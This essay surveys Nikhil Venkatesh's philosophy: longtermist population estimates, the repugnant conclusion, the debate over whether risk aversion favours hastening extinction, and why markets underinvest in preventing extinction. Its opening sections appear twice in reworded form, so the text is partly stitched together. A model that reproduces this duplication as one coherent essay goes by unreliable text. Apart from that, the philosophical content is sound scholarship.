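# Nikhil Venkatesh on utilitarianism, effective altruism and catastrophic risk

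## Venkatesh's utilitarianism and the case for weighing the far future

Nikhil Venkatesh is a moral and political philosopher and a Leverhulme Early Career Fellow at the University of Sheffield. He previously worked at the London School of Economics and King's College London. According to his Sheffield profile, his research aims to bring utilitarianism and socialism together. Some of his research bears on how much priority to give to preventing human extinction. He has written with Kacper Kowalczyk on risk aversion and extinction, and on his own about whether capitalism serves the far future badly.

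Utilitarianism is the view that one morally ought to choose what results in the most overall well-being. In his doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* (2023), Venkatesh takes overall well-being to be the sum of everyone's well-being, weighted equally. When outcomes are uncertain, the natural extension is to maximise expected well-being, which is the sum of the well-being in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Most moral philosophers reject utilitarianism, and much of the thesis defends it, notably against Bernard Williams's charge that utilitarians cannot be committed to their own projects.

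Effective altruism is both a project and a movement to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Many effective altruists, though not all, are utilitarians. Longtermism, which developed within the movement, is the view that the best way to benefit others is to influence the very long-term future, hundreds, thousands or perhaps millions of years away. Weaker forms make this one priority among several. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

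### The argument from numbers

Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, applies the longtermist argument to economic structures. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. How good an economic structure is depends, at least in part, on its effects on people's welfare.
2. Future people's lives matter no less than ours.
3. Fewer than 10^10 people (ten billion) are alive now, while 10^14 (a hundred trillion) are still to come in expectation, and far more of them will live in the very far future than in the near future.
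4. So most of the welfare effects of a present economic structure will fall on the very far future.

Step 4 does not follow from the number of future people alone. The structure's effects must also reach those people, and in a direction that someone could predict. Venkatesh addresses that problem separately, and his answer is discussed below.

The figure of 10^14 future lives comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. In their smallest scenario, humanity stays on Earth and lasts 10^4 centuries, or a million years, with 10^10 lives per century. A million years is within the usual range for a mammal species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives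 for a billion years. Venkatesh calls the estimate their most conservative because it leaves out space settlement and human-like artificial intelligence. Their largest scenario, in which digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10^45 lives.

These are expected numbers, so uncertainty about the future can raise them far more than it lowers them. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the total, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred.

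Venkatesh qualifies the figure in a footnote, referring readers to doubts about population and about the use of such numbers in general.

Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster, and to lower levels, than people commonly realise. According to Geruso's outline of the chapter, *depopulation and longtermism*, if the whole world's fertility rate fell to the present rate in the United States and stayed there, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever live, compared with about 120 billion births so far. That is less than one three-thousandth of 10^14. Births would drop from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350, so most of those 30 billion people would be born within the next few centuries and very few would live in the very far future.

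Geruso presents depopulation as a risk rather than a forecast, and as a threat that longtermists should address. Even someone who gave depopulation a 99% chance, and the million-year scenario the remaining 1%, would still expect about 10^12 future people.

The philosopher David Thorstad's complaint goes deeper, I think it is fair to say, because it concerns how the sum is done.

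## Venkatesh's utilitarianism and the case for weighing the far future

Nikhil Venkatesh is a moral and political philosopher and a Leverhulme Early Career Fellow at the University of Sheffield. He previously worked at the London School of Economics and King's College London. According to his Sheffield profile, his research aims to bring utilitarianism and socialism together. Part of it bears on how much priority to give to preventing human extinction, including his work with Kacper Kowalczyk on risk aversion and extinction, and his own work on whether capitalism serves the far future badly.

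Utilitarianism is the view that one morally ought to choose what results in the most overall well-being. In his doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* (2023), Venkatesh takes overall well-being to be the sum of each person's well-being, weighted equally. When outcomes are uncertain, the natural extension is to maximise expected well-being, which is calculated by multiplying the well-being in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. Most moral philosophers reject utilitarianism, and much of the thesis defends it, notably against Bernard Williams's charge that utilitarians cannot commit themselves to their own projects.

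Effective altruism is a project and a movement that aims to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Many effective altruists are utilitarians, but not all. Longtermism, a branch of effective altruism, is the view that the best way to benefit others is to influence the very long-term future, hundreds, thousands or perhaps millions of years away. Weaker forms treat this as one priority among several. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

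### The argument from numbers

Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, applies the longtermist argument to economic structures. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

1. How good an economic structure is depends, at least in part, on its effects on people's welfare.
2. Future people's lives matter no less than ours.
3. Fewer than 10^10 people (ten billion) are alive now, while 10^14 (a hundred trillion) are still to come in expectation, and far more of them will live in the very far future than in the near future.
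4. So most of the welfare effects of a present economic structure will fall on the very far future.

The number of people in the far future does not establish step 4 by itself. The structure must also affect those people, and in a predictable direction. Venkatesh addresses this problem separately, and his answer appears below.

The figure of 10^14 lives comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), in which the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the claim that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. In their smallest scenario, humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species. With 10^10 lives per century for 10^4 centuries, the total is 10^14. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper instead derives the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives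 for a billion years. Venkatesh calls the estimate Greaves and MacAskill's most conservative and notes that it ignores space settlement and human-like artificial intelligence. Their largest scenario, in which digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10^45 lives.

Uncertainty about the future can raise the expected number of future people far more than it lowers it. As Greaves and MacAskill point out, a 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves that number. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred.

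Venkatesh qualifies the figure in a footnote, referring readers to a much lower estimate of the future population and to serious worries about how longtermists use such numbers.

The lower estimate comes from the economists Dean Spears and Mike Geruso, who argue in *With a Whimper* (2023) that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster, and to lower levels, than people commonly realise. According to Geruso's outline of the chapter, *depopulation and longtermism*, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever live if the whole world fell to the present fertility rate of the United States and stayed there. That compares with about 120 billion births so far, and is less than 1/3,000 of 10^14. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, so most of those 30 billion people would be born within the next few centuries and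 the very far future would be close to empty.

Geruso presents depopulation as a risk, not a certainty, and wants longtermists to address it. Even someone who gave depopulation a 99% chance, and the million-year scenario the remaining 1%, would expect about 10^12 future people.

The worries about method come from David Thorstad, who argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics* (2023), among other things, that leading estimates ignore background risk, the chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity in this century or a later one. If the total risk is a constant r per century, the chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. If each century also holds 10^10 lives and the future has no fixed end, the expected number of future lives is 10^10 × (1 − r)/r. That is 40 billion at a risk of 20% per century and about a trillion at 1%. To get back to 10^14, the risk would have to be about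 one in ten thousand in every century.

Many longtermists put the risk of extinction this century at 15 to 20%, so the people most worried about extinction have the least basis for claiming that reducing the risk is enormously valuable. They can still make that claim if they also expect the risk to fall soon to a very low level and stay there, a hypothesis Thorstad mostly leaves aside in this paper. Accounting for background risk also changes practical estimates. In one model, a large biosecurity programme cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $50 to $200, so the programme is no longer clearly better than spending the money on global health now.

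Venkatesh need not worry much about this, because he assumes less than longtermists do. He assumes only that very long-term effects count when we judge an economic system, perhaps alongside its short-term effects and its justice. The long-term effects need not be the most important ones.

He also judges systems rather than individual acts, which is his answer to the gap before step 4. Over the centuries, one person's act may have both good and bad effects, with no way of telling which will outweigh the other. Or the act may only make something happen sooner. In the thesis's example, if a researcher cures cancer but a similar laboratory would have found the cure a few years later, the difference lasts a few years. Feudalism, by contrast, was the dominant economic system in Europe in 1000 AD and has surely affected the present, while it is much less obvious that any particular European of the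 time had a predictable effect on us. This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that feudalism made us better or worse off in a way that someone in 1000 AD could have foreseen. The premise is also modest enough that a reader could accept it and still give the far future very little weight compared with poverty today.

### The repugnant conclusion

People today can affect the far future by changing how well its inhabitants live or, as in preventing extinction, by changing whether it has any. The importance of preventing extinction depends partly on whether an extra good life makes the world better. If it doesn't, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of everyone who would have followed them would be no loss in itself. If it does, the welfare of all those later people would be lost too, and the case for preventing extinction is far stronger.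 Venkatesh notes that longtermists tend to think the future will be better if there are people in it.

That premise is controversial. Southan (2022) notes that Greaves and MacAskill have a version of their case that doesn't need it, which is to look for ways to raise the average well-being of a large future population of roughly fixed size. But this version is not much help with extinction, because extinction would change the size of that population.

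In their main calculation, Greaves and MacAskill value outcomes by total welfare. On that view, a larger population can make up for lower welfare per person without limit. Ten billion lives at a welfare of 100 add up to a trillion units, and so do a trillion lives at a welfare of 1. Adding a few more people at a welfare of 1 makes the larger population the better outcome. Derek Parfit named this kind of result the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

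Venkatesh (2020), in *Repugnance and Perfection*, gives a formulation that comes to this. Take any possible population of at least ten billion lives, all of very high positive welfare. If other things are equal, some larger possible population would be better, even though every life in it has very low positive welfare. (A life has positive welfare when it has more of what makes a life good for the one living it than of what makes a life bad.)

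Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit's "Up Down Argument" reaches it from three principles that most people find attractive. Under benign addition, a population gets better if everyone in it gains a little and new lives of positive welfare join it. Under non-anti-egalitarianism, one population is better than another if its welfare has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution. Under transitivity, if X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Some made-up numbers show how these principles combine.

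| Population | Lives and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Up | 10 billion at 101, 1 trillion at 1 | 2.01 trillion | 1.99 |
| Down | 1.01 trillion at 2 | 2.02 trillion | 2 |

"Up" is better than "Start" by benign addition. "Down" is better than "Up" because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off. By transitivity, "Down" is better than "Start", which is the repugnant conclusion.

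Venkatesh responds by asking what these barely good lives would be like. Parfit pictured drab ones whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. But these lives would also have no moments of dominant pain or grief, which everyone alive has. Venkatesh suspects that we imagine how bored we would be living them, and so picture something worse than the case stipulates. Other kinds of life could have the same low total. A "Cinderella life" has a long miserable stretch followed by everything an excellent life contains, and a "Job life" has the two in reverse order. In a "chronically irritated" life, a person has the friendships, art and achievements of an excellent life, but a background pain takes away most of the enjoyment. A huge population of such people does not seem so obviously worse than ten billion very happy ones.

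He then separates the repugnant conclusion from a stronger claim, which he calls RC2. The repugnant conclusion is that, for some kind of barely good life, a large enough number of such lives would be better than any given excellent population. RC2 extends this to every kind of barely good life, including drab ones.

This difference matters for perfectionism, a well-known way of trying to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Perfectionists give special value to the best things in life, such as love, art and great achievement. James Griffin suggested that we could stop moving towards ever larger and worse-off populations at the point where those things disappear, and Parfit tried something similar in his last papers. Venkatesh replies that they do not disappear in Cinderella, Job and chronically irritated lives. A larger population would probably have more of them and better ones, with more artists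 learning from one another. So perfectionism gives a reason to reject RC2, since drab lives contain none of the best things, but if anything it supports the repugnant conclusion. The Up Down Argument works even if the move from "Up" to "Down" counts as an improvement only when nothing is lost in art, friendship and the rest, because a "Down" population of Cinderella lives meets that condition.

Venkatesh allows that a moderate perfectionist might resist this argument by holding that the extra suffering in such a population always outweighs its extra art, though he thinks this position retains little of perfectionism. Another objection is that adding bad times to a good life does not simply subtract from its value, because the shape of a life matters too. Venkatesh answers that his argument requires only that some amount of added badness, placed somewhere in the life, would bring an excellent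 life down to a barely good one, which is hard to deny.

Accepting the repugnant conclusion while rejecting RC2 conflicts with Venkatesh's own theory, because it requires thinking that two lives of equal welfare can add different amounts of value to the world. A utilitarian who adds up well-being cannot think that, and so has to accept the drab world as well. Venkatesh reminds such a utilitarian that barely good lives may be better than they sound. He acknowledges that anyone else who keeps the three principles as they stand must accept RC2 along with the repugnant conclusion.

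In 2021 Venkatesh was one of 29 people, including Zuber, Greaves, MacAskill and Spears, who signed *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a short statement in the journal *Utilitas*. They hold that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory matter and may prove decisive. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion, and they disagree about why a theory that implies it need not be rejected. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, while others point out that the enormous populations may never be a real option. The statement removes an objection to the longtermist premise that extra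 good lives make the world better, but it gives no positive reason to accept that premise.

### Counting persons equally

In *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, Venkatesh (2025) argues that giving everyone's well-being equal weight leads, given how money affects people, to a preference for more equal wealth. Another $500 would roughly double a Bangladeshi factory worker's annual income, but Jeff Bezos would hardly notice it. Being poorer than others also does harm of its own. In the same paper, he complains that utilitarians in effective altruism often neglect equality in favor of questions such as population ethics and existential risk. In the thesis, he is less sure how far equal weighting extends. He admits to "a waning sympathy" for beings millions of years away, especially artificial ones or those whose well-being is quite unlike his, and finds longtermism more plausible when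 he thinks of future people as part of the same human story. He leaves open whether this is prejudice or the start of an argument. If it is an argument, it weakens the estimates that include digital minds well before it affects the 10^14 figure.

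## Whether aversion to risk could favour extinction

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew disputes longtermists' usual assumption that anyone who wants the most overall well-being should maximise expected well-being. A theory of which outcomes are best does not settle how to choose when we don't know which outcome we will get, and he thinks it can be rational, and perhaps morally required, to play safe. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), he argues that a longtermist who played safe might have to hasten human extinction instead of preventing it. *The Monist* published the final version in 2024, in the same issue as a reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*.

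Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He expects many readers to treat its conclusion as a reason to reject consequentialism or the longtermists' theory of value, but he is agnostic himself. In an earlier paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), he hopes that the argument contains a mistake but admits that he hasn't found one.

### Pettigrew's argument

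The argument has three premises.

1. Efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one.
2. Morality requires a risk-averse decision rule.
3. On plausible numbers, such a rule ranks hastening extinction above preventing it.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Anyone who prevents extinction does not control what happens next, and most people might end up living in pain, perhaps enslaved to a small oligarchy. Some safety work may also add to the danger directly. For example, some virologists engineer more dangerous viruses so that they can prepare vaccines, and a criminal could use those viruses to hold whole societies to ransom. Pettigrew thinks that research on AI safety and nuclear safety could similarly give bad actors a blueprint.

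He then assigns utilities to four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and he assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (a billion years, 10 billion people at a time) | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling (long but mediocre, or happy but shorter) | 10^11 | almost 99% |
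| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

These probabilities are necessarily guesses, but they are generous to longtermists, since they make the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

A donor can leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. (Pettigrew writes 1 in 10,000, but uses the smaller figure in his formulas.) The Quiet End Foundation works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity and shifts the chances by the same amount in the other direction. Giving to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion units and giving to the Quiet End Foundation lowers it by about as much, so by this measure the longtermist is right.

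### Risk-weighted expected utility

Many people do not choose as expected utility theory requires. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, people tend to prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of assigning utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility.

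The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows both. It tells people to maximise risk-weighted expected utility, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh write as

REU = Σ [r(p(≥x)) − r(p(>x))] · u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, p(≥x) is the probability of an outcome at least as good as x, and p(>x) is the probability of a better one. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 and represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, each outcome's weight is its probability, and the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², worse outcomes get weights greater than their probabilities.

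Equivalently, one can start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. In an invented example, misery is worth −100, extinction 0 and happiness +100, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

- Expected utility: (0.2 × −100) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.5 × 100) = +30.
- Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p²: −100 + (0.8² × 100) + (0.5² × 100) = −100 + 64 + 25 = −11.

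Guaranteed extinction has a value of 0 under both rules, so the risk-averse chooser prefers it to the gamble, even though happiness is two and a half times as likely as misery.

Pettigrew uses a milder function, r(p) = p^1.5. Someone with this attitude would trade an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird or none for a guaranteed 35 or so. The function has large effects on very small probabilities, even though it seems to express ordinary caution in the bird example. The weight of the long happy future falls to about 1/300 of its probability, while that of the miserable future rises by half, so the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one. On Pettigrew's numbers, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation gains about 15 million units by making misery less likely and loses about 6 million by making the happy and middling futures less likely. Giving to the Happy Future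 Fund is worse than not giving at all.

The result depends heavily on the chance of misery. If it were 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the ranking would reverse. A more cautious chooser, with r(p) = p², would keep favouring the Quiet End Foundation until the chance fell to about 1 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so premise 3 shows only that risk aversion could favour extinction.

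Buchak's theory is controversial. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she defends it against critics, including Pettigrew, who hold that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. By 2022 Pettigrew was defending it too. One objection concerns a birdwatcher who twice chooses a guaranteed 49 species over an even chance of 100. The second gamble would have paid off if and only if the first had failed, so she sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows both choices are coming, she will compare the two plans and take the 100, and that if she doesn't know, she has made no mistake.

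Premise 2 comes in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form holds that each of us should use our own attitude to risk in moral decisions, so only risk-averse people have a reason to favour extinction. On the stronger form, everybody has such a reason. Pettigrew supports it with the case of a mountaineer leading seven others on a rope, who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch without consulting them. All eight agree about the odds, how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad an injury would be, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He concludes that when our choices might seriously harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people today are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be much the same.

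### Whose attitude to risk counts

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh dispute every step of this argument. They start with the strong form of premise 2, arguing that we have little reason to take other people's attitudes to risk into account at all.

For Buchak, an attitude to risk is a person's own judgement about how to pursue goals under uncertainty. If it is only that, we can't infer from it what is good for the person. Someone acting in that person's interests then has little reason to adopt the same attitude, except perhaps as a legal proxy or an elected representative.

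If attitudes to risk do show what is good for people, a different problem arises. Ann and Bob both have preferences like those in Allais's example, and a policy-maker must choose between two policies.

| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | small benefit | small benefit | small benefit |
| First policy, Bob | large benefit | nothing | nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | large benefit | nothing | small benefit |
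| Second policy, Bob | small benefit | small benefit | nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob prefers it because he would rather have a 1% chance of the large benefit than a 2% chance of the small one. If their preferences show what is good for them, the first policy is better for both. Yet in each column the two policies produce the same benefits, sometimes with Ann and Bob swapped, so an impartial policy-maker should think them equally good. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh avoid the contradiction by denying that preferences about risk reflect people's interests. They acknowledge that one could instead give up this kind of impartiality and be impartial only between people's prospects.

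They also see no principled reason to give cautious people extra weight. A policy-maker could average all the reasonable attitudes instead. A duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent would explain why the mountaineer should turn back. It would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation.

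This seriously weakens the claim that everyone must choose cautiously, but it does not affect the weak form of premise 2, because someone who is already risk-averse does not need to be told to adopt anyone else's caution. The duty about consent, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest without endorsing, could even help Pettigrew, since nobody in a long, miserable future will have agreed to the risk of it.

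Pettigrew could also answer that a utilitarian needs some way to choose a risk function. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, he compares the problem to a disagreement about probabilities. Two people with the same evidence can both be rational even if one thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising and the other thinks 25%. Utilitarianism doesn't determine whose figure to use when choosing on their behalf. It seems natural to pick one that we can justify to both, and he thinks the same goes for attitudes to risk. The comparison has some force, but it will not persuade a utilitarian who thinks that only maximising expected utility is rational.

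In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) is more sympathetic to the idea of respecting other people's attitudes to risk, but he thinks Pettigrew applies it in the wrong way. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies one collective risk function to the totals. The alternative is to use each person's own risk function to work out how good the gamble is for them, and then add up the results. In a case like Ann and Bob's, Pettigrew's method ranks the two policies equally, while the alternative favours the policy that both people want. Mogensen argues that respect requires the alternative. But a consequentialist can't adopt it, because it ranks one policy above another whose outcomes are equally good however things turn out. So the ideal of respect that supports the strong form of premise 2 belongs to a different moral theory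 from the one Pettigrew is challenging.

Pettigrew responds that we must justify our choice of risk function to people, not the final decision. He says they were solving a different problem from ours, because they cared about their own welfare and we cared about the total. Mogensen replies that in his case the two options tie under every risk function, so using the risk function of the people affected made no difference, and telling them we used it would be no defence. This reply seems right. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh take such cases to show that attitudes to risk are no guide to people's interests, while Mogensen takes them to show that respecting those attitudes is not a consequentialist aim. A utilitarian could accept either conclusion and resist the strong form of premise 2.

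### People who do not exist yet

Even if we should defer to the attitudes of people alive now, extending this to future people is harder. Our choices affect who those people will be. A couple who wait ten years to have a child will have a different child, who could hardly complain about the delay. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's second reply, which again attacks premise 2, is that our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk.

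In one of their examples, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up craving stability. The later child is certain of a satisfactory life, and will grow up to love risk. Whichever child you have, theirs is the only attitude to consult, and it implies that you should have made the other choice. The earlier child's caution favours waiting, while the later child's love of risk favours the gamble of having the earlier child.

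One repair is to judge each option only by the attitudes that would exist if you took it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh test this with a choice of where to raise a child, who would grow up cautious in a quiet suburb and bold in the city centre. In either place the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but both outcomes are slightly better in the suburb. The repaired rule still ranks the city higher, because the gamble looks better to someone with a bold attitude. The rule also applies different attitudes to risk to different options, which risk-weighted expected utility theory forbids.

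Pettigrew anticipated part of this. He says that if every population that might come to exist would reject a risk, we should reject it too. He also considers whether people in a long happy future might evolve to be less cautious, and replies that the caution of people in a miserable future should count for more, because they are the ones who stand to suffer. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and they point out that the puzzles come back even if some are merely less risk-averse than others.

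These examples show that Pettigrew's rule can't be right in general, but it could still be right about extinction, because if all the likely populations were cautious enough, the differences between them would not change the ranking. He could also return to Buchak's original principle of using the most cautious reasonable attitude whenever we don't know someone's attitude to risk. That attitude stays the same whoever comes to exist, so the puzzles disappear. According to Mogensen, Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution at about r(0.5) = 1/6, which is more cautious than either function used above. But Pettigrew has rejected this principle as too strong, since it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would object to it.

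Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. To judge how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know their welfare in every possible outcome, but a person has no welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. We could count only people who are certain to exist, but that leaves out nearly everyone in the far future. We could treat non-existence as a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as saying that logic has a temperature. Or we could assess each possible population separately and then combine the results, but this has strange effects. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers a gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56. Mogensen's objection is more general than Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's, since it applies even if everyone who might ever live has the same attitude to risk. But it works only against someone who accepts that respect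 means starting from each person's own prospects, and Pettigrew doesn't accept this.

### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

In their third reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh attack premise 3. This reply matters most because it applies even to people who are very risk-averse. If the aim is to avoid a long miserable future, they say, we can work on that directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism or to end war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to achieve a given cut in the chance of misery by making the happy and middling futures more likely than by making extinction more likely. This work would also help people alive today.

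Pettigrew's own numbers support them. The gift to the Quiet End Foundation reduces the chance of a miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A charity that achieved the same reduction without making extinction more likely would be the better choice, and it would need to cut the chance of misery by just 1/100,000 of its present size. Some way of spending the money on preventing tyranny could very likely do that.

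The other problem is that no Quiet End Foundation is likely to exist. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his plan would work only if everyone complied and nobody conceived by accident. Realistic ways of hastening extinction are violent or reckless, such as burning fossil fuels to trigger catastrophic climate change, building weapons for a great-power war, or rushing towards dangerous artificial intelligence. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that these would also make a long, miserable future more likely. Advanced AI, for example, might disempower humanity without killing everyone. A risk-averse chooser would see an enormous difference between the two outcomes, because extinction is worth roughly nothing on Pettigrew's scale, while a long and miserable survival could be the worst outcome of all. A method that added even one in a trillion to the chance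 of such misery would cancel the whole gain from a quiet end.

Pettigrew could accept all this and still challenge longtermists' priorities, which was his aim. On his numbers, a risk-averse donor should prefer doing nothing to funding work that only prevents extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that such a donor has a better option than hastening extinction, but that option is improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Longtermists disagree about how practical it is to improve the future. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, one participant suggested that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than changing the long-term course of the future.

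Even a pessimist has a reason to delay extinction, because a surviving humanity might learn to prevent terrible futures elsewhere in the universe. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede that, under risk-weighted expected utility, this possibility can instead count against delay. In their example, ours is one of two planets with civilisations. There is a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth +100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble is not worth taking on either planet. We can end our civilisation now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting us end both.

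Going extinct now leaves a 30% chance of one dystopia and a 70% chance of one utopia, which has a value of −2 under the theory. Waiting gives a 15% chance of a dystopia we can't reach, a 50% chance of two dead planets and a 35% chance of a utopia we can't reach, which has a value of −15.5. So the theory favours going extinct at once, although waiting might have let us stop the other gamble too. Adding the middle outcome reduces the weight on the utopia more than the weight on the dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to abandon the theory. It is at least awkward for anyone who favours extinction to prevent a bad gamble.

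## Why markets may do too little to prevent extinction

Preventing extinction and improving the long-term future both cost money, and private investors decide where much of the world's money goes. In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, Venkatesh argues that we should expect them to spend too little on either.

Venkatesh defines capitalism as an economic structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production under the pressure of market competition. This definition excludes command economies, because their decisions rest on political power. It also excludes economies of worker cooperatives, even if the cooperatives compete in markets, because their members decide as workers and not as owners. Capitalism in this sense comes in degrees. States always take some part in production, so no economy is purely capitalist, but Venkatesh thinks it reasonable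 to call ours capitalist because capitalism predominates.

Venkatesh makes a weak claim, that concern for long-term welfare supports making the economy less capitalistic, and a strong claim, that it supports replacing capitalism as the predominant form of economy. He is more confident of the weak claim, though he says that even his arguments for that are not conclusive. The weak claim rests mainly on economics, while the strong claim also depends on how much political power capitalists have.

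### Future people cannot pay

Markets account for our effects on other people through prices. People pay firms for products they enjoy, for example. An externality is an effect that prices do not reflect. Passers-by enjoy a beautiful front garden for free, so the gardener will probably plant less than passers-by would like. A firm that burns coal pays for mining and transport, but not for the damage its carbon dioxide does, much of which will fall on people who are not yet born.

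People in the far future cannot buy or sell anything today, so every effect on them seems to be an externality. Venkatesh considers a reply drawn from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a forester is choosing whether to plant oaks or redwoods, which nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest before she dies, so she cares what the buyer will pay. The buyer cares what the next buyer will pay, and so on down to the owner who finally sells the timber. This chain of owners gives the forester a reason to plant what people centuries from now will want.

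Broome acknowledges that the chain carries only expectations about future preferences, which may be wrong. Venkatesh thinks this is a minor problem, since anything we do for the far future relies on expectations. His main objection is that the chain may break. Over ten thousand years, a government might expropriate the forest, a foreign power might colonise it, or people might abolish money or come to think it wrong to sell trees. However confident the forester is that people will want cherry trees, she must be less confident that they will both want them and be connected to her by an unbroken series of sales. Even if humanity were certain to survive, a chain with a 0.1% chance of breaking each year would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years.

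Human survival is a public good, which means that nobody can be excluded from it and that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Nobody can therefore sell it the way they sell timber. Venkatesh follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in concluding that markets will supply too little protection against extinction.

Venkatesh imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, develops a technology that would make extinction much less likely. Suppose that deploying it would cost $10 billion, that Alphabet's shareholders would together pay $1 billion for their own extra safety, and that eight billion other people would each pay $10 for theirs. The technology would be worth $81 billion to people alive now, but a company that only maximises profit would not deploy it unless it could collect from the rest of us. Each of us would be just as safe if we let others pay, and future people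 cannot pay at all.

Alphabet might instead have a technology, perhaps a kind of AI, that is slightly useful but makes extinction much more likely. Selling it could be profitable, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The public would not pay Alphabet enough to keep it off the market, since people would be just as safe whether or not they contributed.

I think this is the better of Venkatesh's two economic arguments, and it doesn't require longtermism. The private incentive is far too small even if we count only the eight billion people alive today. Counting future people makes the shortfall much larger, but in the case of extinction this is true only if adding good lives makes the world better.

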